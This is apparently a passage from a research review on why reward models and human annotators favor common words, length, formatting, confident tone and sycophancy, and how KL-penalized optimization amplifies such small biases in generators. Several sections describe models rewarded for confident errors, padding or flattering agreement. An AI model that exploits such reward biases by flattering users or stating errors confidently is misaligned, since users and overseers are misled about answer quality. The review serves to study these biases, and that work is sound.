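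Common words also tend to be positive, and positive words suit a question about the best thing ever. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, adjusting for how positive or negative each word is.

| Question asked for | Models that scored frequent words higher | After adjusting for positive and negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
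| The worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Word frequency is arguably a better measure of ease than a large model's probability, since it matches reading times well. But after the adjustment, the effect almost disappeared for "best", even though that question means nearly the same as the one with "greatest". The evidence for the effect is most convincing for "worst", where a preference for positive words can't explain it. Some common words may also be better answers, since most people would understand "love" and few would understand "felicity". The preference has exceptions too. For example, one model gave "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, a score of 4.22, close to the 4.28 to 4.56 it gave the various spellings of "love".

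Christian and colleagues compare the result to the mere-exposure effect but suspect it comes from the base model each reward model started from. A base model learns to give common words high probability, and some of that tendency could remain after training on preferences. If so, the reward models would favor frequent words even if their annotators did not.

### Predictable stories

If preference data teaches models to favor typical text, a model should favor it more after training on such data than before. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in two families of open 7-billion-parameter language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families have public versions from successive training stages, including a stage in which the model is trained on pairs of answers ranked by preference. They had every version write short stories and judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The judges were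 ordinary language models that chose between two stories, not reward models trained to give scores.

Training clearly made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed how the models judged stories. As measured by a base model from the other family, stories by the trained versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. When the question was which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The data are compatible with growth of up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. By comparison, an α of 0.57 would put the preference of OLMo-2's judges for the more predictable story in an average pair about 6 points above an even split. Training therefore doesn't seem to have given these judges anything close to the full preference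 that Zhang and colleagues estimate.

Before any training on preferences, OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred predictable stories, by about 2.5 points for an average pair, but Zephyr's base model did not. This fits the suspicion that some of the preference for common words comes from base models, though one small effect in one model family is weak evidence.

The experiment was also limited to ten writing prompts and two small models, and a mistake in the code made the question read "The more better response is". The wording probably did little harm, since the judges could still tell a story from a scrambled version of itself. A more serious problem is that the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so a judge that preferred later-stage stories for their quality would also appear to prefer predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore report only that they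 found no growth in the preference, and draw no conclusion about which way the judges lean.

They then tried to make cleaner pairs, with stories by the same model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, made the stories less predictable but also damaged some of them. In one story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but some of the less predictable ones again made no sense. When the researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six.

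Eight pairs and two readers are too few to show how often this happens. But the same problem could affect the HelpSteer estimate, because those answers also came from a language model that picked its words partly at random. Some of the less typical answers may have been unlucky samples, with an odd word or a broken line of thought that a five-point correctness rating didn't capture. Annotators would have been right to mark such answers down, and their ratings would still have produced a positive α.

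## Why do long, formatted and confident answers win comparisons?

Length, bullet points and a confident tone are easy to notice when comparing two answers, while typicality is hard to judge by eye. Annotators tend to prefer longer, formatted and confident answers, sometimes rightly, because a longer answer can contain more and a list can be easier to use.

### Longer answers win, up to a point

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analyzed about 50,000 votes from LMSYS-Arena, a public website where users compare answers from more than 70 language models. Winning answers averaged 192 words, and losing answers averaged 160. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, found a much weaker tendency for longer answers to win among 29 professional annotators who compared answers in Chinese.

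| Data | Who chose | Average length, chosen | Average length, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | Website users | 192 words | 160 words | +20% |
| CHEEMS test set, public prompts | Professional annotators | 438 characters | 454 characters | −4% |
| CHEEMS test set, real users' prompts | Professional annotators | 437 characters | 446 characters | −2% |
| CHEEMS training set | Professional annotators | 440 characters | 433 characters | +2% |
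| CHEEMS training set | GPT-4o | 458 characters | 394 characters | +16% |

The professional annotators tended to choose the longer of two answers when the lengths differed moderately, but the shorter one when the gap was very large, a pattern that their averages don't show. Wen and colleagues describe these preferences as not very pronounced. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a similar pattern in English, where ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. People may therefore dislike very long answers because of the repetition rather than the length.

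These figures can't show that length itself wins votes, because better models may also write longer answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) came closer by having one group read answers and another hear the same answers in a synthetic voice. The 94 participants rated answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Each extra unit of length, presumably one standard deviation, raised ratings by 4.9 points among readers and 3.5 among listeners.

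Readers and listeners got identical words, so extra information can't easily explain the gap of 1.4 points between them. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners relied less on length because they couldn't skim an answer or see its size. But listeners also had to hear every long answer in full, and their trials averaged 136 seconds, against 79 for readers. The gap may therefore reflect impatience with long recordings as much as a bonus for long text. The gap was also barely significant (p = 0.045). The 3.5 points that remained in audio could come from better content or from a liking for length that doesn't depend on seeing it.

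### Length as a sign of strength

*How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* (2025) describes two ways extra arguments can persuade people. They can give people more to think about, or lead them to apply a simple rule that more arguments are better. Only the second would lead annotators to choose an answer that is longer without being better.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested the rule of thumb that "length implies strength". Psychology students first spent a few minutes listing their beliefs about protecting the environment and what they had done about it. One to two weeks later, 120 students each read an interview with a supposed biology student who argued against protection. He made three arguments, which were either strong or weak and either long (about 160 words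 each) or short (about 80). The long versions were wordier and more detailed but gave essentially the same information.

The students then gave their own opinion and rated the arguments and the speaker, all on 15-point scales. These are the differences between students who read long arguments and students who read short ones, averaged over strong and weak arguments:

| Beliefs and actions listed | Students | Movement toward the speaker's opinion | Rated strength of the arguments | Rated expertise of the speaker |
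|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 39 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 41 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| More than 6 | 40 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +2.2 |

Length clearly changed opinions only among students who had little to say about the topic. This fits the theory, since people who can't evaluate an argument have to go by something else. The evidence that knowledge made the difference is weaker, because the effect of length did not differ significantly between the groups (p < 0.17).

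The other two columns fit annotation less well. Annotators are supposed to judge how good an answer is, not whether they agree with it, so the closest measure is the rated strength of the arguments, which length did not significantly affect. Length did raise the speaker's rated expertise overall (p = 0.05), most of all among the students who knew most. That pattern may be chance, since each group had only 8 to 14 students for each version of the interview, but it doesn't support the idea that only ignorant annotators reward length.

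But each student read only one interview. Length may matter more when annotators compare two answers, as clarity did in Forster and colleagues' experiments with drawings.

In a related 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo had people read arguments for a new graduation exam. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), a Japanese summary of the experiment, reports that when the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments influenced readers and their quality did not. When the exam was due the next year, quality mattered instead, and adding weak arguments made the message less persuasive.

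Working conditions could explain why the Chinese annotators cared so little about length. They had about 12 minutes for each three-way comparison, making about 40 in an eight-hour day, and could look up facts. Visitors to a voting website have less reason to be careful. But the two groups also judged different answers in different languages, which could explain the difference too.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

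Zhang and colleagues also counted how often particular kinds of formatting and tone appeared in winning and losing answers. They took GPT-4's choices from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own. They then tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 pairs for each feature, each pairing an answer that had the feature with the same answer after the feature was removed.

| Feature | Human votes: winners with it | Human votes: losers with it | GPT-4: winners with it | GPT-4: losers with it | GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with it |
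|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% | 89.5% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% | 80.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 88.8% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 87.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 86.8% |

If the formatting of two answers to the same prompt were unrelated, the human votes would imply that answers with lists beat answers without them about 58% of the time, and that answers with bold text beat answers without it about 63% of the time. The true figures are probably higher, because some prompts lead both models to write lists, so fewer pairs in which only one answer has a list must account for the same gap between winning and losing answers.

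Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favor bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 favors links and emojis. But the answers people chose also contained links and emojis slightly more often than the ones they rejected, so people and GPT-4 may differ only in how strongly they favor them. The human and GPT-4 counts come from different answers, and models that format heavily may also write better answers. Only the counterfactual pairs rule out this last possibility, and no human annotators judged those pairs.

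In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much one-sided data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatting. From UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, they removed the examples that contained the formatting they wanted to test. They then added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting. After training reward models on the mixture, they measured how often each one scored the formatted version of an answer higher.

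| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. They had such a large effect partly because the two answers in each pair had the same content, so only formatting could explain the label. The researchers had also removed the examples that could have contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, plain answers sometimes beat formatted ones, so a few hundred one-sided pairs would probably have less effect. The percentages also measure only how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much.

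It is less clear why people like formatting. Lists and bold text may make an answer feel easier to process, but the fluency experiments used drawings, contrast and repetition, not bullet points. The experiment with readers and listeners hints that people may like formatting because it helps them skim, which listeners can't do, but it tested length rather than layout.

People may also prefer lists because they are useful. Someone following a recipe can find the next step faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph. Exclamation marks don't make anything easier to find, so their appeal needs another explanation. People may read them as friendly or enthusiastic, or may have learned that models with a cheerful tone tend to give good answers. Vote counts can't show which of these explanations is right.

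### Confident answers seem more accurate

The best-known evidence on confidence is now historical, because it comes from language models of 2023, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to answer cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another to answer assertively, as an expert would. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the answers for seven kinds of error, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals to answer:

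| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but less than a tenth as often in assertive answers.

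The evidence from the crowdworkers is stronger than the evidence from the researchers. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Assertive answers may therefore not have contained more errors, but crowdworkers would have been wrong to trust them more even if the true error rates were equal.

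Confident answers also tended to get higher quality ratings. One group of annotators rated quality, a separate group rated assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. However, the second group was asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Good answers are usually more persuasive, so the wording probably inflated the correlation.

One explanation is that people treat confidence as a sign of competence. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students read strong or weak arguments from a source with high or low expertise. When the students had little at stake, the source's expertise influenced them more than the quality of the arguments. Crowdworkers are in a similar position. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay of £0.60 per pair and median earnings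 of just over £13 an hour imply that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair. Few people can check two answers for seven kinds of error in that time, so they may be tempted to judge by tone instead.

This evidence applies indirectly, because the students were told who the expert was and didn't have to infer it from a confident tone. Research on speech is a closer match. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which people found non-native speakers less credible, so the way someone speaks can affect whether others believe them. But if any sign of expertise were enough to hide errors, complex language should have hidden them too, and the crowdworkers' error rates hardly changed with complexity.

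A halo effect is another possible explanation. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their bad overall impression apparently affected their judgment of the facts. A confident tone could create a good impression that leads annotators to report fewer errors, even if they don't think about the writer's expertise.

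### What has to be equal

Researchers have to give annotators two answers with the same information before they can call a preference for length a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests AI judges this way by pairing 50 answers with padded versions that add words but no facts. Another 25 pairs compare a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get every cut pair right, so only the padded pairs can reveal a bias. Three of the judges favored the padded answers, even though they also chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of the cut pairs.

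*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) tested whether people prefer informative descriptions to padded ones of similar length. Its 30 participants chose between descriptions of a photograph. One original caption mentioned three girls playing a video game together. The padded version began "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls" and added no information, while the informative version mentioned that they were sitting side by side and using Nintendo Wii controllers with wheels. Participants clearly preferred the informative descriptions (p < 0.001), and neither word frequency nor a readability score explained their choices. People can therefore tell content from padding in a sentence or two about a picture they can see. The result doesn't show whether they would reward padding when the information is equal, or notice it in a 400-word answer about tax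 law.

Even true and relevant information can make an answer worse if the question didn't call for it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and concise replies to straightforward questions. A fair test of length therefore has to account for how much detail the user needs.

A test for formatting bias should compare two answers with the same words but different formatting, as in the counterfactual pairs that Zhang and colleagues made. Even then, if the score is supposed to measure usefulness, a higher score may be justified for a numbered recipe, but not for a condolence letter with bold text scattered through it.

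Confidence is the hardest to isolate, because telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. One of the cautious models that Hosking and colleagues tested was asked how to make sloe gin. It replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Annotators who marked this down were right. They would also be right to prefer a direct answer to a hedged one if both were correct and the model had good grounds for its claim, since the hedging would mislead. A clearer test would compare two answers with the same mistake, one stating it as fact and the other warning that it might be wrong. The warning makes the second answer more useful, so annotators who still chose the confident one would be showing a bias.

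## Do the biases come from the annotators or from the models?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers with the same mistake. One answer stated it directly, and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tended to score the direct answer higher. They also marked down correct answers that began with this hedge, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Crowdworkers similarly overlooked errors in assertive answers, but the resemblance doesn't show where the models got the preference.

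A reward model could come to prefer confident answers in three ways. Annotators may prefer them just as strongly, and the model learns the preference from them. Annotators may prefer them only slightly, and the model gives confidence much more weight than they do. Or the preference may come from somewhere else, such as the answers that developers chose for comparison, labels written by another AI model, or the pretrained network that the reward model started from. Better instructions for annotators could reduce a bias learned from them, but would do little about one that the pretrained network already had.

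### Five features, judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models on five features: length, structure (such as a list), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were real ones from a public chatbot website. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

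GPT-4o wrote the answers and made the counterfactual pairs by double rewriting, first adding the feature and then removing it. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying mistake in the appendix, since the sample pair for structure looks right.

Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, the judges were research participants recruited through Prolific who had passed a test for AI tasks and had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge, but they knew what they were testing.

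The four reward models were open, had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated how often the version with more of the feature won, which they call skew, and how often a model disagreed with the human majority, which they call miscalibration. The last column below is calculated from their agreement rates, which count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds.

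| Feature | Human majority chose the version with more of it | Reward models scored that version higher | Human verdicts that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% | 42% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% | 57% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | 22% |

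On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of annotators in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two responses with the choices made by people and by a reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

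Some of the disagreement comes from the panel itself. Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time, which is more often than the panel did on length or sycophancy. A model can't reliably match a majority that might have gone the other way with three different people. Inconsistent human choices also pull a correlation toward zero, which may explain part of the gap between −0.12 and +0.36, but they can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

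### Copying can look like exaggeration

Skew can make a reward model seem to exaggerate annotators' preferences when it has copied them accurately. In the earlier example, annotators choose the formatted version 60% of the time and the model learns the right bonus, 0.4 points. If nothing else differs, the formatted version scores higher in every pair, so the model's skew is 100%, even though it still correctly predicts that people will choose the formatted version 60% of the time. We would therefore expect an accurate copy to have a skew further from 50% than the human rate.

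This makes structure the best candidate for a copied bias. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. A model that learned this rate would give structure a bonus of about 0.64 and score the structured version higher in most counterfactual pairs, as these models did. The panel also usually preferred the structured version. However, the low rate of disagreement is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because if people and models each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would still disagree in only about 19% of pairs.

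Length is different because the panel usually preferred the shorter version, while the models usually scored the longer one higher. Copying the panel's taste would have produced the opposite preference. The training data don't explain it either. Length correlated with winning about as much there as in the panel's choices, so longer answers had no general advantage that a model could have copied or exaggerated. However, a raw correlation can hide a real bonus for length if the longer answers in the data were also worse in other ways.

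The models have little preference about jargon, since 47.5% is close to an even split, whereas the panel clearly dislikes it. In the training sample, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. Jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real technical content, so the people or models that labeled those pairs may have rewarded the content. When GPT-4o adds jargon to a simple answer about exercise, the jargon comes without that content, and people dislike it.

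The models' preference for vague answers may partly be a preference for structured layout. In the published example, the panel chose the specific answer, which is continuous prose. The vague answer is a series of labeled topics such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", so models that favor structure would probably favor it even if vagueness had no effect on their scores.

The bias also depends on the kind of scorer. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three general chatbots judge the same pairs, and the chatbots chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often.

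### Who labeled the training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues say that people chose the winning answers in the training data. But *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of each label in version 0.2 of the data, which the four reward models used, and most came from other models. For this version, Skywork removed 4,957 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark.

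| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 54,582 | 71% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 11% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 9% | Listed as human, but apparently a rule applied to GPT-4's labels |

Liu and colleagues took the WildGuardMix pairs from the dataset's training portion and counted a refusal as the winner if the prompt was harmful and as the loser if the prompt was harmless. GPT-4 checked the labels on the generated answers in that portion, and people audited only 500 items (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). Liu and colleagues then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. People therefore decided about 9% of the winners in the Skywork data, or 18% if we accept the "human" entry for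 WildGuardMix. Even the HelpSteer2 annotators rated answers one at a time, and Liu and colleagues turned their ratings into pairs.

In the Magpie data, ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer was paired as the winner against the lowest-scoring one. Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion. They attributed this to a rating bias in ArmoRM and lowered the smaller model's scores when deciding which pairs to keep, but this did not change which answer won within a pair.

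The 65.5% figure for structure therefore mostly reflects the choices of ArmoRM and GPT-4. Those models may have learned the preference from people and passed it on to the reward models, but the Prolific workers did not label any of the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data into misaligned preferences. Their results show that these reward models disagree with people about padding and jargon, but can't show that the models exaggerated what they learned from human annotators, because they had hardly any.

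### Models learn only from the differences they see

Even when people write every label, the developer decides which answers they compare. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, the labels can't show whether annotators like bullet points.

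To find out what each dataset can measure, the researchers converted every answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A small network then broke these differences down into 32 recurring features, and a language model described each one in words. A regression estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

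Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model was prompted to give four answers with diverse values, which differed in content but had a fairly consistent style. A reward model trained on Community Alignment would therefore have little chance to learn the annotators' stylistic tastes, even if they were strong.

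Movva and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that people like formatting. On LMArena, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher than answers without them, after the adjustment for length. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so accuracy in math or coding can't explain the difference, but the models that format heavily may still write better answers in other ways. Tastes varied between datasets. Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, while the annotators for PRISM and for another dataset, HH-RLHF, disliked them.

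Developers can even reverse a bias by changing the comparisons used for training, without any change in human taste. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school math problem and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, which means they penalized length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

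### How a weak tendency could grow

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes how a reward model can exaggerate a real human tendency. Reward models learn that simple features such as length tend to predict which response wins, then memorize the training pairs that break the pattern. On unfamiliar pairs they have no memorized exceptions, so they reward the simple feature.

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time in pairs that are otherwise equal. A model that can't memorize learns to add a bonus of about 0.4 to the longer answer's score, because a larger bonus would increase the loss on the 40% of pairs where the shorter answer wins by more than it reduced the loss on the rest. A model that memorizes those exceptions can learn a much larger bonus without raising its training loss. It would then greatly exaggerate a real preference among the annotators. This example shows only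 that exaggeration is possible. Measuring it requires comparing a model with the people who labeled its data.

The same research found that reward models memorize how a dataset was built. In PRISM, memorization depended on which language model had written an answer, and in Community Alignment, it depended on when the annotators were recruited. Neither factor has much to do with what people in general prefer.

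Some biases are hard to connect to human taste. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors answers with extra spaces between words. Extra spaces make text harder to read, so fluency theory predicts that people would dislike them. The model also often favors answers with made-up content. Hurried annotators could plausibly have caused this bias, since they might not check whether an impressive detail is true.

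### A preference for one language model's style

Reward models may also favor text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein and colleagues tested this with ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each answer, they calculated how probable it was according to one language model, compared with the others:

Δs = s(this model) − median of s(the other models)

Here s is the answer's log-probability divided by its size in bytes, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. If s is −0.50 under a Llama model and its median under the other models is −0.60, Δs is +0.10, so the answer is unusually Llama-like. Δs differs from typicality because text that is equally probable under every model has a Δs of about zero.

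They then correlated Δs with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers. The average strength of the correlation, ignoring direction, was 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model. Every reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in strength with some individual language models, some positive and others negative. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in score ranks, and one of 0.4 accounts for 16%.

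Fein and colleagues conclude that a preference for certain models' styles contaminates the scores. This may be right, but the same correlations could arise in two other ways. If one language model writes better than the others, answers that resemble its output will tend to deserve higher scores. The analysis also pools answers to different prompts, although the Bradley–Terry formula only makes scores comparable within a prompt. If a reward model gives high scores to anything about cooking, and Qwen is unusually good at predicting recipes, the scores will correlate with Qwen-like text even if style has no effect. Comparing only answers to the same prompt would avoid this second problem.

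If the preference is real, annotators could still be part of the cause. They may have chosen one model's answers for their accuracy, and the reward model may have learned to recognize that model's phrasing, even though the annotators didn't favor the phrasing itself.

### What the pretrained network contributes

The most direct evidence that annotators aren't the only source of the biases comes from training different networks on the same labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) again used the ten open reward models from the test of frequent words to score one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. Compared with the models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", lower. On average, the ten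 top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about relationships and none about individual goals. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about individual goals.

The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues gave each word a score based on p, its probability as an answer according to Gemma, and q, its probability according to Llama:

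score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Weighting by the average probability prevents words that neither model would produce from dominating the result. In a comparison of a small Gemma model with a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest. The lowest was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text, which means that the Gemma model was much more likely to put its answer in bold. Language models can therefore differ in formatting before they become reward models. With larger Gemma models, however, the difference in bold text almost disappeared, while the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" remained.

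Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings. On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a larger dataset, about 100,000 preference pairs largely removed it. A reward model built on Qwen favored relationship words even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others.

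Since the labels were identical, annotators can't have caused these differences. But the experiment measured values in one-word answers, not style in full ones, and Christian and colleagues think that preference training handles style and tone effectively. The earlier formatting experiment supports this view for lists, since the reward model trained without formatted examples had almost no preference for lists. Among image models, CLIP shows little of the bias toward attractive faces found in the reward models built on it, and HPSv2 and PickScore developed different color preferences although both started from CLIP. A pretrained network is a more likely source of a preference for common or probable words, because it was trained to predict words.

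### A test that could settle a case

No experiment described so far compares a reward model with its own annotators on clean pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with a human panel on such pairs, but the panel had not labeled the training data. Christian and colleagues controlled the training data but did not test the annotators who labeled it.

A decisive test would have a group of annotators judge ordinary comparisons with counterfactual pairs mixed in. The researchers would train a reward model on the ordinary comparisons only, then have it score the counterfactual pairs. They should measure how much higher the model scores the formatted version rather than how often it does so. If annotators choose the formatted version 60% of the time, a model that copies them will score it about 0.4 points higher on average. A gap of 1.2 points, which predicts that people will choose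 it 77% of the time, would show that the model exaggerates their preference. If annotators are evenly split and the model still clearly scores the formatted version higher, the bias comes from somewhere else.

Reward models can also be overconfident about everything, which would inflate the formatting bonus along with every other difference. The researchers would first have to rescale the scores so that they correctly predict the annotators' choices on ordinary pairs kept out of training. They would also need enough judgments to estimate the annotators' own bonus precisely. With 400 choices, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about five points, so the true bonus could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. That is precise enough to detect a reward model that triples the bonus, but not one that exaggerates it by 20%.

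Two variations would help to find the source of a bias that the annotators don't share. Training several pretrained networks on the same labels would show how much the bonus for formatting depends on the network. Removing every training pair in which the answers differ in formatting would show whether the bonus remains when the labels contain no direct information about it.

The researchers would then repeat the experiment with different instructions, assigning annotators at random. One group might choose the answer they would rather read, and the other the more accurate one. Suppose the second group chooses the formatted version only 52% of the time. A reward model that copies its annotators should then give formatting a bonus of about 0.08 instead of 0.4. If the bonus stays at 0.4 under both instructions, the annotators' judgment can't be setting it.

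## How do small biases grow when a generator is optimized?

Annotators who choose a formatted answer over an equally good plain one 60% of the time have only a mild preference for formatting. A reward model can reproduce that preference exactly by scoring formatted answers 0.4 points higher, yet a generator trained on its scores may end up formatting almost everything. How far the generator goes depends on how hard the developer pushes it toward high reward, known as optimization pressure.

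### Training with a KL penalty

Developers rarely train a language model on reward alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, which is the probability the generator gave to each output before this training. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new distribution ‖ starting distribution)

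Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the penalty's strength, so a small β means strong optimization pressure.

Suppose all outputs have equally good content and the generator formats 10% of them at first. If q is the share it formats after training, the quantity to maximize is

0.4q − β × [q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9)]

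Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.4/β

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of formatting. Training adds 0.4/β to it, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.4/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is exp(4), or about 55, so the odds rise from 0.11 to about 6.1 and the share of formatted outputs rises from 10% to 86%.

| β | Odds of formatting multiplied by | Formatted outputs after training |
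|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

Each formatted output adds 0.4 to the reward, and only the penalty limits how many the generator produces. The annotators' 60% is not a target in this calculation. At β = 0.1, formatting 86% of outputs adds 0.34 and the penalty subtracts 0.16. Formatting all of them would add 0.40 and the penalty would subtract 0.23, which is slightly worse overall.

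The same reasoning works for any number of outputs and any reward r. The best new distribution is

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution as an idealization. Real training algorithms come close to it only if they run for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model.

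Differences in content between real outputs don't necessarily reduce the bias. If both styles have the same mix of good and bad content, the content terms cancel out and the odds of formatting still rise 55-fold, even as the generator learns to write better answers.

### Picking the best of several outputs

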